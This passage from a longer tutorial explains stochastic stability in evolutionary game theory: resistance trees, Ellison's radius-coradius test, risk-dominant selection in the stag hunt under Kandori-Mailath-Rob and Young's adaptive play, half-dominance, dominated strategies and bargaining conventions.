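C has the lowest stochastic potential, so it is the only stochastically stable class. The direct move from A to C is the most difficult, but the population can go through B instead.

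Young's definition of resistance allows for such detours, so the entry for A→C would be 4 instead of 5. This would lower the total resistance of each of the three trees containing A→C by 1, but none of the lowest totals would change. The same holds in general, because for any tree with an arrow that represents a detour, there is a tree made only of direct moves whose total resistance is no higher.

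### Why the cheapest tree wins

The proof relies on the Markov chain tree theorem, an exact formula for the stationary distribution. Pitman and Tang (2016), in *Tree formulas, mean first passage times and Kemeny's constant*, report that Freidlin and Wentzell first used it as a lemma in their work on random dynamical systems, and that Leighton and Rivest later named it.

The formula applies to any finite chain in which every state can be reached from every other. It uses trees on the individual states. The weight of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. Let γ(x) be the sum of the weights of all trees with root x. The long-run share of time in x is γ(x) divided by the sum of γ over all states. In the earlier two-state example, the only tree with root A is the arrow B→A, with weight 0.001, and the only tree with root B is A→B, with weight 0.01. The shares of time in A and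 B are therefore 1/11 and 10/11, as before.

Biswas (2022), in *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains*, presents a short proof that Rajeeva Karandikar adapted from Freidlin and Wentzell. In the long run, the process must enter each state y as often as it leaves it. It is therefore enough to show that, for every y,

Σ γ(x) P(x, y) = γ(y) Σ P(y, x),

where both sums run over all states x other than y.

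Each term on the left comes from a tree with root x and an extra arrow from x to y. The tree already contains a path from y to x, so the extra arrow closes a loop. Each term on the right comes from a tree with root y and an extra arrow out of y, which also closes a loop. In both cases, the diagram has one arrow out of every state and a single loop, which passes through y.

Every such diagram appears exactly once on each side. For example, suppose y = C and the diagram is the loop A→B→C→A. Removing the arrow into C leaves C→A→B, a tree with root B, so the diagram belongs to the left-hand sum. Removing the arrow out of C leaves A→B→C, a tree with root C, so it belongs to the right-hand sum too. Its weight is the product of the same three probabilities in both sums, so the two sums are equal.

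Now let the noise become small. A tree's weight is a product of terms that shrink like powers of ε, so it shrinks like ε raised to the tree's total resistance. The sum γ(x) contains many such weights, but the one with the smallest exponent dominates. If a move in the A, B, C example with resistance r has a probability of exactly ε^r, the sums are

γ(A) = 2ε⁶ + ε⁷,
γ(B) = ε⁵ + ε⁶ + ε⁸,
γ(C) = ε⁴ + ε⁷ + ε⁸.

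| ε | Share of time in A | Share of time in B | Share of time in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 9.7% | 88.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Root A has two minimum-resistance trees and C has only one. The second tree only doubles A's leading term, and the ratio of A's share to C's still shrinks like ε².

This formula uses trees on all the states (101 of them for 100 stag hunters), whereas Young's theorem uses trees that connect only the recurrent classes. The other states add no resistance, because each has a zero-resistance path into some class. One can therefore turn any tree on the classes into a tree on all the states by replacing its arrows with paths of least resistance and attaching the other states along zero-resistance paths. Young proved that no tree on all the states has lower total resistance than the best tree built this way.

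If two classes tie for the lowest total, both are stochastically stable. For example, if the resistance from C to B were 2 instead of 3, B and C would tie at 4. With the probabilities above, the process would spend half its time in each in the limit. But if the probability of moving from C to B were 3ε² instead of ε², it would spend three quarters of its time in B. The resistances therefore determine which classes keep a positive share, but not how large the shares are. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions* (2012) gives an exact method for calculating the limiting shares.

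### Radius and coradius

Listing trees identifies the stable class but doesn't show how long the population takes to reach it. *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability* (Ellison, 2000) introduced a test that often does both by comparing how hard it is to leave a class with how hard it is to reach it.

The radius R of a class is the lowest resistance of any path out of its basin of attraction. For each state outside the class, some path to the class has the lowest resistance, and the coradius CR is the largest of these lowest resistances. If R is larger than CR, every stochastically stable state belongs to the class. The same test can be applied to several classes taken together.

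In the example, the lowest-resistance path out of C leads to B and has resistance 3, so the radius of C is 3. The lowest-resistance path to C has resistance 2 from B and 4 from A, so the coradius of C is 4. Since the radius is less than the coradius, the test is inconclusive for C. It is also inconclusive for A and B, which each have a radius of 2 and a larger coradius.

Ellison's modified coradius, CR*, accounts for the classes where the population can rest along a path. A path's modified resistance is its total resistance minus the radius of every intermediate class, not counting the classes where the path begins and ends. The path from A to C through B has a resistance of 4, and the radius of B is 2, so its modified resistance is 2. The path from B to C also has a resistance of 2. The modified coradius of C is therefore 2, which is less than its radius of 3, so C is stochastically stable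 by Ellison's test.

Rearranging a tree, a technique known as tree surgery, shows the reason for the subtraction. The tree C→B→A has root A and costs 6. To make C the root, we add the path A→B→C, which costs 4. B now has two outgoing arrows, and C has one although a root should have none, so we delete the old arrows B→A and C→B, which subtracts 3 + 3. This leaves the tree A→B→C, which costs 4.

The same operation works on a tree with any other root. The new path adds its resistance to the total, but deleting the old arrow from each intermediate class reduces the total by at least the radius of that class, and deleting the arrow from C reduces it by at least R, the radius of C. The total therefore changes by at most CR* − R. When R is larger than CR*, this change is negative, so for every tree with a different root, there is a tree with root C that has lower total resistance.

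The modified coradius also bounds the waiting time. In Norman's statement of Ellison's theorem, if R > CR*, the expected wait to reach the selected class from any starting state is at most of order ε^(−CR*). For C, the bound is a constant times ε⁻². Pitman and Tang's tree formula gives the exact expected wait. Starting from A, the population takes on average about 210 periods to reach C when ε = 0.1 and about 20,100 when ε = 0.01, both close to 2/ε².

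If the four mistakes on this path had to happen together, the wait would be of order ε⁻⁴, or around 10,000 periods at ε = 0.1. But the population can settle at B after two mistakes and stay there until two more occur. Ellison describes this as evolution by small steps between intermediate steady states. A later section discusses whether such waits are short enough to matter in a real society.

Sandholm and Staudigl (2014) point out in *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I* that the radius of a class gives the order of the time to leave it for any other class. The resistance to a particular class, however, may understate the time to reach it, because the process may get stuck in a third class. For example, the move from B to A has a resistance of 3, which suggests a wait of about 1,000 periods when ε = 0.1. The expected wait is about 5,300 periods and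 grows like ε⁻⁴, because a population that leaves B usually goes to C first and stays there for a long time.

### When the tests fail and the trees multiply

Ellison's tests are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that the resistance from A to B rises to 3, while the resistances from B to C and from C to B fall to 1 and 2. The minimum-resistance trees for A, B and C then have total resistances of 5, 5 and 4, so C is still the only stable class. But its radius is now 2 and its modified coradius is 3, so even the modified test does not identify it. The radius of C is low because the population can easily move from C to B. This makes little difference in the long run because returning from B to C is even easier, which the tree comparison takes into account but the radius does not.

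When a test fails, one can always use the trees, but their number grows quickly. With n classes there are n^(n−2) trees for each root, so three classes have nine trees in all and ten have a billion. Betz and Le Roux note that an algorithm can find the minimum-weight tree for a given root without listing them all, in a number of steps proportional to n². Checking all n roots therefore takes on the order of n³ steps, which for ten classes means thousands of steps. Their own algorithm is equally fast under their weaker conditions, and it also computes how quickly the share of each unstable state vanishes.

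The number of states is a harder problem, because one must first find the recurrent classes and the resistances. Mathpix's *Introduction to Social Dynamics through Tree Surgery* includes a program for a stag hunt among nine players on a grid. A state records each player's choice, so there are 2⁹, or 512, states. With 36 players there would be about 69 billion, too many for even an efficient algorithm to go through on an ordinary computer.

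In such models, theorists usually reason about the shape of the tree with the lowest total resistance. The tutorial does this for a larger grid whose opposite edges are joined, with payoffs that make Hare the better choice when two of a player's four neighbours hunt hare. If the grid contains a stable block of hare hunters, one mistake at its edge is enough to make the block grow. If everyone hunts stag, two mistakes by diagonal neighbours are enough to start a block. Leaving all Hare takes at least as many mistakes as there are players on the grid's diagonal. All Hare must therefore be the root of the tree with the lowest total resistance, and theorists don't need to work out the resistances between the other stable patterns.

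Young's theorem also assumes a finite number of states. If people can choose any amount of money or effort, their choices can be rounded to a finite grid, but Newton shows in *Stochastic stability on general state spaces* that rounding can change which state is stable. One of Newton's examples, described here for ten people and a threshold of three, concerns contributions to a common project. Each person contributes between 0 and a maximum above 1. If at least three people contribute 1 or more, everyone moves halfway from their current contribution towards 1. Otherwise, everyone halves their contribution. In addition, for each r from one to ten, exactly r people choose a new amount at random with probability ε^r.

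The two rest points are everyone contributing 1 and everyone contributing 0. On any reasonable finite grid, people who repeatedly move halfway towards 1 eventually reach exactly 1. It then takes eight simultaneous mistakes to bring the number who contribute at least 1 below three, but only three simultaneous mistakes to leave the state where nobody contributes. Full contribution is therefore stochastically stable on the grid.

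With a continuous range of amounts, someone who falls below 1 moves ever closer to 1 but never reaches it. They no longer count towards the threshold unless another random choice lifts them to 1 or above. Mistakes can therefore accumulate one at a time, however far apart they are, and the population leaves full contribution after a time of order 1/ε. Leaving zero contribution still requires three mistakes close together, which takes a time of order 1/ε³. The only stochastically stable state is now the one where nobody contributes.

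Newton traces the failure to the different ways the population can approach a rest point. When all ten people approach 1 from above, eight mistakes are needed to upset the state, but when only three do, one mistake is enough, however close everyone is to 1, so no single number can serve as the resistance. If the resistance from near each rest point is the same along every approach, Young's theorem and Ellison's radius–coradius test also hold for infinite sets of states. Newton gives sufficient conditions for this, including continuous responses and error distributions that vary regularly from state to state. Many common economic models satisfy these conditions.

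## Why does the risk-dominant equilibrium win in two-strategy games?

In a two-strategy game with two strict equilibria and equally likely mistakes, the equilibrium that takes more mistakes to leave is stochastically stable. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) counted these mistakes in quite different models, and both found that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected, even if everyone would earn more at the other one.

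### Counting mistakes in the stag hunt

Kandori, Mailath and Rob assumed a finite population in which each player is equally likely to meet any other. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) presents a convenient version of their model. In each period, every player has some chance of revising their strategy. Those who revise choose a best reply to what the others are doing now, without forecasting what they will do next. Each player also independently makes a mistake with probability ε and chooses the other strategy instead. Mistakes may come from slips, experiments, or newcomers who don't know the history of play.

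In a population of 100 hunters, each faces the other 99. Stag and Hare give the same payoff when exactly 66 of those 99 hunt stag. Because hunters don't count themselves, a stag hunter sees one fewer stag hunter than a hare hunter does. Suppose that indifferent hunters keep their strategy.

- If there are 67 or more stag hunters, each hare hunter sees at least 67 of them and gains by switching. Each stag hunter sees at least 66 and stays.
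- If there are 66 or fewer, each stag hunter sees at most 65 others and gains by switching. Each hare hunter sees at most 66 and stays.

Without mistakes, the population therefore moves from any mixed state to all Hare or all Stag, and these are the only recurrent classes. Moving from all Hare into Stag's basin of attraction takes 67 mistakes. From all Stag, 34 mistakes leave 66 stag hunters, who then switch to Hare.

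The mistakes need not all happen in the same period, because hunters who have erred may get no chance to revise before others err too. Each mistake still multiplies the probability by ε, so the probability of leaving all Hare shrinks like ε⁶⁷ and that of leaving all Stag like ε³⁴. The ratio of time spent at all Stag to time spent at all Hare therefore shrinks like ε³³. This makes all Hare the only stochastically stable state, although all Stag gives everyone a higher payoff.

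Small changes to the rule move these counts by at most one. Under Kandori, Mailath and Rob's original rule, players compare the average payoffs that stag hunters and hare hunters currently earn. Weidenholzer notes that this is a form of imitation, since players ignore how their own switch would change the numbers of stag and hare hunters.

| Rule | Mistakes to leave all Hare | Mistakes to leave all Stag |
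|---|---|---|
| Best reply, indifferent players stay | 67 | 34 |
| Best reply, indifferent players choose at random | 66 | 33 |
| Original rule, indifferent players choose at random | 67 | 33 |

### Why the larger loss decides

The same count works for any symmetric game with two strict equilibria, all A and all B. Write L(A) for what a lone deviator loses at all A, and L(B) for what a lone deviator loses at all B. If a share q of a player's opponents play B, then B pays more than A when qL(B) > (1 − q)L(A), which is the same as

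q > L(A) / (L(A) + L(B)).

Leaving all A takes mistakes by a share of the population about equal to a deviator's loss at all A divided by the sum of the losses at all A and all B. Leaving all B takes mistakes by about the remaining share. A deviator loses more at the risk-dominant equilibrium, so leaving it takes mistakes by more than half the population, and reaching it takes mistakes by less than half. In a large enough population, it is therefore the only stochastically stable state. In the stag hunt, a deviator loses 2 at all Hare and 1 at all Stag, so leaving all Hare takes mistakes by about two thirds of the population, and leaving all Stag takes mistakes by about one third.

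The condition on population size is needed because the number of mistakes must be a whole number. Suppose a shared stag is worth 3.9, so that Hare is only just risk dominant. With 100 hunters, it takes 51 mistakes to leave the all-Hare state and 49 to leave the all-Stag state. With four hunters, it takes two mistakes to leave either state, so both are stochastically stable.

The higher payoff at all Stag doesn't help because only the losses from deviating enter the formula. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) uses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 4 each, while a hare hunter gets 3 beside a stag hunter and 2 beside another hare hunter. The payoffs at the two equilibria now differ by 2 instead of 1, but the losses are still 2 and 1, so the numbers of mistakes are unchanged.

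All Hare is still selected if we add 100 to both payoffs a hunter can get when the partner hunts stag, even though everyone then earns 103 at all Stag and 2 at all Hare. The extra 100 depends only on the partner's choice, so it doesn't affect which choice is better for the hunter.

### The stag hunt with frequent mistakes

These results concern the limit as mistakes become rare. Sandholm calculated the stationary distribution for 100 stag hunters who err quite often. They revise their strategies one at a time, and with probability ε = 0.10 the revising hunter picks a strategy at random. Half of these random picks are the better strategy, so a hunter chooses the worse one with probability 0.05. Nearly all of the probability is on states where 88 to 100 hunters choose Hare.

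The calculation is simple because the number of stag hunters changes by at most one at a time, so it is enough to balance the traffic between neighbouring states. Write μ(n) for the share of time with n stag hunters. As long as Hare is the better reply,

μ(n) / μ(n − 1) = (101 − n)/n × 0.05/0.95.

The first factor compares how many hunters could switch in each direction, and the second compares how likely they are to do so. For n = 1 the product is about 5.3, so the population has one stag hunter over five times as often as it has none. The product stays above 1 up to n = 5 and then falls below it, so five is the most common number of stag hunters. At this noise level the population stays near the selected equilibrium, in which all 100 hunters choose Hare, but is exactly there only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

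Once Stag becomes the better reply, the second factor changes from 1/19 to 19. Multiplying the ratios across the whole range gives the states on Stag's side 19⁻³³, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴³, times the weight of those on Hare's side. The exponent 33 is the difference between 67 and 34 mistakes. In a population of ten, the corresponding exponent is 3, and all Stag is still almost 7,000 times rarer than all Hare.

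Sandholm also proves that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected even when some mistakes are more likely than others. When players meet at random, payoffs are linear in the population shares, and the result holds for a broad class of rules in which the chance of a mistake depends only on how much payoff the player loses by making it.

### Adaptive play

Young wanted to explain how people could learn to coordinate with little rationality and no common knowledge of the game. His model, adaptive play, allows for different roles, such as buyer and seller. In each period, people drawn at random, one for each role, play the game once. Before choosing, each person looks at k of the last m plays, picked at random. The person treats the frequencies in this sample as a forecast of what the others will do and chooses a best reply to it. Occasionally, someone makes a mistake and picks a strategy without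 regard to the sample.

The state of the process is the record of the last m plays. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions* illustrates this with a game about keyboard layouts, using a memory of four periods. Each state consists of two four-letter strings, one for each side's recent choices, so there are 256 possible states.

A convention is a state in which the record shows the same strict equilibrium m times in a row. Every possible sample then leads people to the same choices, which they repeat until someone makes a mistake. Without mistakes, conventions are the only individual states that the process can never leave.

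But the process may also cycle and never reach a convention. Young therefore considered weakly acyclic games, in which, from every combination of strategies, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium. The class includes coordination games and games in which all players have the same interests. It excludes games like Blume's earlier example, in which two groups can cycle forever.

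Young proved that in a weakly acyclic game, adaptive play without mistakes reaches a convention with probability one if each person samples a small enough part of the record. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) lists this beside a result by Friedman and Mezzetti (2001) for a related process, in which people sample and then switch to any better strategy, not necessarily the best one.

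### Why people must not see everything

Bokrantz gives an example in which two people each choose whether to yield. If exactly one yields, that person gets 1 and the other gets √2, about 1.41. Otherwise, both get nothing. The game has two strict equilibria, each with one person yielding.

Suppose everyone sees the whole record (k = m) and the two sides made the same choice as each other in every recorded period. Both sides then have identical evidence and choose the same best reply, so they fail to coordinate again. The new play enters the record, which still looks the same from both sides, so the failure continues forever. Nobody is ever indifferent, because that would require people to have yielded in a fraction √2 − 1 of the recorded plays, and this number is irrational.

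When samples are incomplete, chance can break the symmetry. Take a game with two strategies per role and a record at least three times as long as the sample. A convention can then arise in three steps:

1. For k periods, everyone happens to draw the same k old plays. Each side therefore makes the same choice k times in a row.
2. If the two choices don't form an equilibrium, one side happens to draw the old plays for another k periods, while the other side draws the k new ones. The first side keeps its choice and the second switches to its best reply, which gives k periods of equilibrium play.
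3. Everyone then happens to draw only equilibrium plays, until these fill the whole record.

This sequence may be very unlikely, but its probability from any starting record is at least some fixed positive number, so the process will eventually reach a convention. In larger games, the second step may have to be repeated. If a path of at most L best replies leads from each combination of strategies to a strict equilibrium, a record of (L + 2)k plays is long enough for the argument to work.

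That condition is sufficient, but not always necessary. Much of the literature assumes that people sample at most half of the record. In *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024) proved that in a coordination game with two strategies for each player, adaptive play converges with any incomplete sample, even one that leaves out a single play.

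### Mistakes in adaptive play

Suppose pairs of hunters play the stag hunt by Young's rule, and each hunter samples ten plays. If the convention is Hare, a hunter switches to Stag without making a mistake only if at least seven of the ten sampled partners hunted stag, because Stag's average payoff is then at least 2.1. Seven mistakes on one side of the game are enough, because hunters on the other side may draw samples that contain all seven. If enough of them switch to Stag, the first side has a reason to follow.

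Leaving the Stag convention takes only four mistakes, because a hunter who sees six stag hunters and four hare hunters expects 1.8 from Stag and 2 from Hare. The resistance is 7 for leaving Hare and 4 for leaving Stag, so Hare is again stochastically stable.

The same reasoning covers games in which the two roles have different payoffs. Suppose A and B are strict equilibria. Let p₁ be the share of opponents who must depart from A before a person in the first role does better by switching to B, and let p₂ be the corresponding share for the second role. As before, each share equals the person's loss from deviating at A, divided by the sum of the losses from deviating at A and at B.

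Only the more easily persuaded role has to switch first, so the resistance from A to B is about k times the smaller of p₁ and p₂. In the other direction, the thresholds are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, so the resistance is about k times the smaller of those, which is 1 minus the larger of p₁ and p₂. A is therefore harder to leave when the smaller and the larger value add up to more than 1:

p₁ + p₂ > 1.

For games with different roles, Harsanyi and Selten determine risk dominance by multiplying the two players' losses from deviating at each equilibrium and picking the equilibrium with the larger product. In terms of the thresholds, A is risk-dominant when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Expanding the right-hand side gives p₁ + p₂ > 1, the same condition as before. Young's theorem therefore selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, apart from ties due to rounding.

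In the marriage example, suppose either wives own everything or couples own everything jointly. The thresholds found earlier for leaving wives' ownership are five eighths for wives and one quarter for husbands. They add up to seven eighths, which is less than one, so joint ownership is risk dominant. Joint ownership replaces the norm that favours wives because husbands have little to lose by abandoning that norm.

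Rounding matters most when samples are very small. If people look at only one past play, a single mistake can start a shift from either convention to the other, so both conventions keep positive probability as the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

The way people draw their samples can have the same effect. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens (1995) in which the same play can enter a sample more than once. A person may then draw one mistake k times and conclude that everybody has changed their behaviour. One mistake is again enough to leave either convention, so both are stochastically stable, however large the sample. Sampling affects the selection much less when no play can enter a sample twice. Holdahl and van den Nouweland found that the share of the record people see does not affect which convention is most likely in the long run.

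### How the two models differ

| | Kandori, Mailath and Rob | Young |
|---|---|---|
| What a player observes | What everyone is doing now | A random sample of past plays |
| How far back the evidence goes | The current state only | The last m plays |
| Who meets whom | Any two members of one population | One person from each role |
| Mistakes needed to leave all Hare | About two thirds of the population | About two thirds of a sample |

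The last row matters most in practice. In a city of a million stag hunters who all observe each other, it would take about 667,000 mistakes to leave the all-Hare equilibrium. If the hunters follow Young's rule and look at ten past plays, it takes seven mistakes, whatever the size of the city. The seven must occur close enough together to all be in the record, but this is far more likely than most of the population making mistakes at once.

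The matching rule also affects which conventions can exist. In the game of yielding, Young's model allows a convention in which buyers always yield to sellers, because the two roles have separate histories. A single population without roles has no such convention, because each person gains by doing the opposite of what everyone else does.

These differences in information and matching do not change which equilibrium is selected in a symmetric game with two strict equilibria. In both models, people choose best replies and all mistakes are equally likely. The shares of opponents' choices at which people switch strategies are therefore the same, whether they observe the whole population or a sample.

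### When the efficient equilibrium is selected

Suppose that B is the payoff-dominant equilibrium in a symmetric game. Write u(A, B) for the payoff of a player who chooses A when the partner chooses B. In a large population, B is the only stochastically stable equilibrium exactly when

u(B, B) − u(A, A) > u(A, B) − u(B, A).

The left side is what players gain from coordinating on B instead of A. The right side is how much better A does than B when the two players fail to coordinate. In the stag hunt, coordinating on Stag brings an extra 1, but when one player hunts stag and the other hare, the hare hunter gets 2 more, so Hare is selected. If a shared stag is worth 5, the gain from coordination rises to 3 and Stag is selected. With 100 hunters, it takes 40 mistakes to move from all Hare to all Stag and 60 to move back. If a shared stag is worth exactly 4, it takes 50 mistakes either way and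 both equilibria are stochastically stable.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob pointed out that the efficient equilibrium is always selected when both strategies have the same security level, which is the lowest payoff a strategy can give. Because all A is a strict equilibrium, u(B, A) is less than u(A, A), which is in turn less than u(B, B). The security level of B is therefore u(B, A). Since u(A, A) is higher than this, A can have the same security level only if u(A, B) equals u(B, A). The right side of the condition is then zero, and the left side is positive.

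The same argument works if the efficient strategy has the higher security level. Efficiency and risk dominance can conflict only if the efficient strategy has the lower worst-case payoff, as in the Stag Hunt, where Stag's is 0 and Hare's is 2.

Security levels are equal in pure coordination games, where players who fail to coordinate get nothing. Young proved that the equilibrium selected in these games is efficient even when the players have different roles, meaning that no other equilibrium gives every role more. With two equilibria, this follows from the test of risk dominance. A player who deviates alone loses their whole payoff, so the equilibrium with the larger product of payoffs is risk-dominant and is selected. An equilibrium that is better for both roles has the larger product.

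If each role prefers a different equilibrium, efficiency does not determine which one is selected, but the product of the two roles' payoffs still does. In the marriage example, sole ownership gives the spouses 5 and 1, for a product of 5. Joint ownership that gives each spouse x has a product of x², so it is selected over sole ownership when x is greater than √5. Young found the same threshold for the game with all three arrangements.

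## What is selected in larger games, bargaining and contracts?

When a game has only two equilibria, a mistake at one is always a move towards the other. With three or more strategies, people who choose one strategy by mistake may make a different one attractive to everybody else, an effect that pairwise comparisons of equilibria leave out.

Pairwise comparison sometimes gives no answer because, as Miękisz (2012) notes in *Long-Run Behavior of Stochastic Evolutionary Games with Many Players*, A may risk-dominate B, B may risk-dominate C, and C may risk-dominate A. Even a strategy that risk-dominates each of the others may not be selected. Miękisz reports that Young's 1993 paper on conventions contains a three-strategy example. The symmetric game below is another.

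| A player's payoff | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays B | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Plays C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The stochastically stable convention is for everyone to play B, even though everyone earns most when all play C, and C risk-dominates both other strategies. A player who switches to B when everyone else plays C loses 3, compared with 2 for switching to C when everyone else plays B. The corresponding losses for C and A are 8 and 6.

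Suppose people follow adaptive play with samples of 40 past plays and may choose any best reply when indifferent. Starting from all C, it takes 24 mistaken choices of B to make B a best reply, but only 15 mistaken choices of A. Against a sample of 15 A's and 25 C's, C earns 8 × 25/40 = 5 on average, and B also earns 5 because it earns 5 against both A and C. Going from all B to all C takes 16 mistakes, and no indirect route takes fewer. Going from all A to all B takes only 5.

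The minimum for a tree with root B is therefore 5 + 15 = 20 mistakes. The minimum for a tree with root C is 5 + 16 = 21, reached by going from A to B and then to C. All A is ruled out because reaching it from either of the others takes at least 34 mistakes. The totals for B and C differ by only one mistake, but that is enough to make the share of time spent at all C go to zero in the limit.

### A strategy that is best against any half

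Half-dominance is a stronger condition than pairwise risk dominance, and it does guarantee selection. Weidenholzer takes the definition from Morris, Rob and Shin (1995), in which a strategy is p-dominant if it is the only best reply whenever opponents play it with probability at least p, whatever they do the rest of the time. A strategy is half-dominant if it is p-dominant for p = ½. With two strategies, half-dominance is the same as risk dominance.

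The game above has no half-dominant strategy. C is not half-dominant because it yields 4 when half the opponents play C and half play A, while B yields 5. B is not half-dominant because C does better when half the opponents play B and half play C.

If a game has a half-dominant strategy, the convention in which everyone plays it is the only stochastically stable state in a large enough population. Weidenholzer credits the result to Maruta (1997), Kandori and Rob (1998) and Ellison (2000). The proof uses the radius and coradius, which measure how hard a state is to leave and to reach.

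Suppose each of N people is equally likely to meet any of the other N − 1, and let s be the half-dominant strategy. Since s is strictly better than every alternative when exactly half of the opponents play it, it is still the best reply when slightly fewer do. So s is p-dominant for some p below ½.

- **Reaching all s.** Once p(N − 1) people, rounded up, play s by mistake, s is the best reply for everyone else. The others may all revise before the people who erred do, and then the whole population plays s. The coradius is therefore less than p(N − 1) + 1.
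- **Leaving all s.** As long as everyone sees at least p(N − 1) others playing s, nobody gives it up except by mistake. Before anyone's best reply can change, more than (1 − p)(N − 1) people must err. The radius is therefore greater than (1 − p)(N − 1).

The radius exceeds the coradius when (1 − 2p)(N − 1) is at least 1. If p is 0.4, this condition holds for any population of six or more.

### When pairwise comparison is enough

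Many games have no half-dominant strategy, so it would be useful to know when pairwise comparisons can be trusted after all. Kandori and Rob (1998) showed that a strategy which risk-dominates every other is stochastically stable under two conditions, which Opolot (2016), in *Contagion and Equilibrium Selection in Networks*, describes as strict:

- The total bandwagon property: the best replies to any mixture of strategies are among the strategies in that mixture.
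- The marginal bandwagon property: the advantage of a strategy over any alternative is greatest when the opponent plays that same strategy.

The game above violates both. B is the best reply to an even mixture of A and C, although nobody in that mixture plays B. B's advantage over C is 5 against an opponent who plays A but only 2 against one who plays B, which is why moving from C to B took the fewest mistakes when players chose A by mistake.

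When both conditions hold, third strategies offer no such shortcut, because the most effective way to move a population towards a strategy is for people to play that strategy by mistake. The two-strategy count from the previous section therefore applies to each pair. Leaving the pairwise risk-dominant strategy takes mistakes by more than half the population, while reaching it from any other convention takes mistakes by less than half. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) states this as a general test for stochastic stability.

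In an earlier paper, Kandori and Rob (1995) studied larger coordination games and supermodular games, in which a higher choice by others makes a higher choice more attractive. They found that the equilibrium with the highest payoff is stochastically stable in symmetric pure coordination games, where people who fail to match get nothing. Young gives a short proof. If equilibria i and j have payoffs aᵢ and aⱼ, moving from i to j requires mistakes by a share aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) of the population. Leaving the best equilibrium therefore requires mistakes by at least half the population. From any other equilibrium, the move that requires the fewest mistakes goes directly to the best one, and the share required is at most half. The tree made of these direct moves has the smallest total share of mistakes, and its root is the best equilibrium.

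### Adding a strategy that nobody wants

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Kim and Wong (2010) showed that, for any strict equilibrium of a coordination game, adding a single, suitably chosen dominated strategy makes that equilibrium stochastically stable. Game theorists usually assume that adding or removing a dominated strategy makes no difference, since nobody has a reason to play it.

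*Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains the construction, which is easy to apply to the stag hunt by adding a strategy D with a payoff of −600 against every strategy. Against D, Hare yields −400 and Stag yields −200. Both original equilibria remain, and D is worse than Hare and Stag in every case.

If 100 hunters are all playing Hare and one switches to D by mistake, each of the others faces 98 Hare players and one D player. Summed over these 99 possible partners, the total payoff is 98 × 2 − 400 = −204 for Hare and −200 for Stag. Stag is therefore better, and the other 99 hunters may all switch to it before the one who made the mistake revises. One mistake is thus enough to move the population from all Hare to all Stag, while leaving all Stag still takes 34, so all Stag is now stochastically stable.

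The construction works only if people are as likely to choose D, which lowers their payoff by about 600, as to make a mistake that lowers it by 2. This seems to be a weakness of assuming uniform mistakes more than of stochastic stability in general. Still, under that assumption the prediction depends on which absurd options the theorist includes in the game, and the theory has no rule for choosing them.

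Weidenholzer found that the objection loses much of its force when people interact only with their neighbours. Put m people on a ring and let each play with the k nearest on either side. If the original game has a half-dominant strategy, a block of k neighbours who play it can spread it round the entire ring, however large the ring is. A mistaken D, by contrast, affects only the 2k people nearby, so the number of mistakes needed to dislodge the half-dominant strategy grows with m. It remains the only stochastically stable choice, whatever dominated strategies one adds, if

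m > (k + 1)(3k + 1).

With ten neighbours on either side, the ring must have more than 341 people. In a ring of 100 hunters, the objection still applies, because five well-placed D's can turn everyone to Stag, but leaving all Stag takes at least seven mistakes. Weidenholzer (2012) extended the positive result to a grid whose opposite edges are joined.

The evidence for other settings is mixed. Opolot argues that dominated strategies are harmless in large networks where a strategy can spread from a small group. But Miękisz keeps the noise level fixed while the number of players on a grid grows, and finds that a dominated strategy can make another strategy rare in the long run, even one that is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant.

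Choices that nobody makes also matter in signalling games, where an informed player sends a signal and an uninformed player responds. If nobody sends a certain signal, planned responses to it are never tested and can drift until one sender uses it by mistake and a receiver responds as planned. Blume mentions that Nöldeke and Samuelson (1994) studied such games with related techniques, using one population of senders and one of receivers.

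### Bargaining by precedent

A bargaining game may have dozens of equilibria, which the two sides rank in opposite orders. Young studied this problem in a second 1993 paper, using adaptive play.

Suppose tenants and landlords divide a crop worth 1. In each period, one tenant and one landlord each demand a share. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 1 or less, and nothing otherwise. Demands must be on a grid, such as hundredths of the crop. Each person's sample consists of past demands by the other side, and a mistake is a random demand.

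Any division that gives both sides something and leaves nothing unclaimed can become a convention. If tenants always demand 0.4 and landlords 0.6, someone who asks for more gets nothing, and someone who asks for less gets less. If demands are made in hundredths, there are 99 such conventions.

Suppose tenants get utility √x from a share x of the crop, and landlords get utility 1 − x from the rest. The square root makes tenants risk-averse. They prefer half the crop for certain, which gives them a utility of 0.71, to an even chance of all or nothing, which gives them an expected utility of 0.5. Landlords are indifferent between the two.

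Now suppose that the convention gives tenants x, and some tenants demand x + 0.01 by mistake. A landlord who finds a share p of these demands in the sample has two sensible options. Insisting on 1 − x succeeds with probability 1 − p, while giving up a hundredth makes agreement certain. Conceding is at least as good once

p ≥ 0.01/(1 − x).

If landlords are the ones who demand a hundredth too much, the same comparison shows that a tenant concedes once

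p ≥ 1 − √((x − 0.01)/x).

| Tenants' share under the convention | Mistaken demands that make tenants concede, as a share of their sample | Mistaken demands that make landlords concede, as a share of their sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.53% | 1.25% |
| 0.33 | 1.53% | 1.49% |
| 0.34 | 1.48% | 1.52% |
| 0.50 | 1.01% | 2.00% |

There are other ways to leave a convention, such as tenants demanding almost nothing by mistake and tempting landlords to ask for nearly everything. But when tenants get about a third, these mistaken demands must make up well over half of a sample, so small concessions are by far the easiest way to leave the convention.

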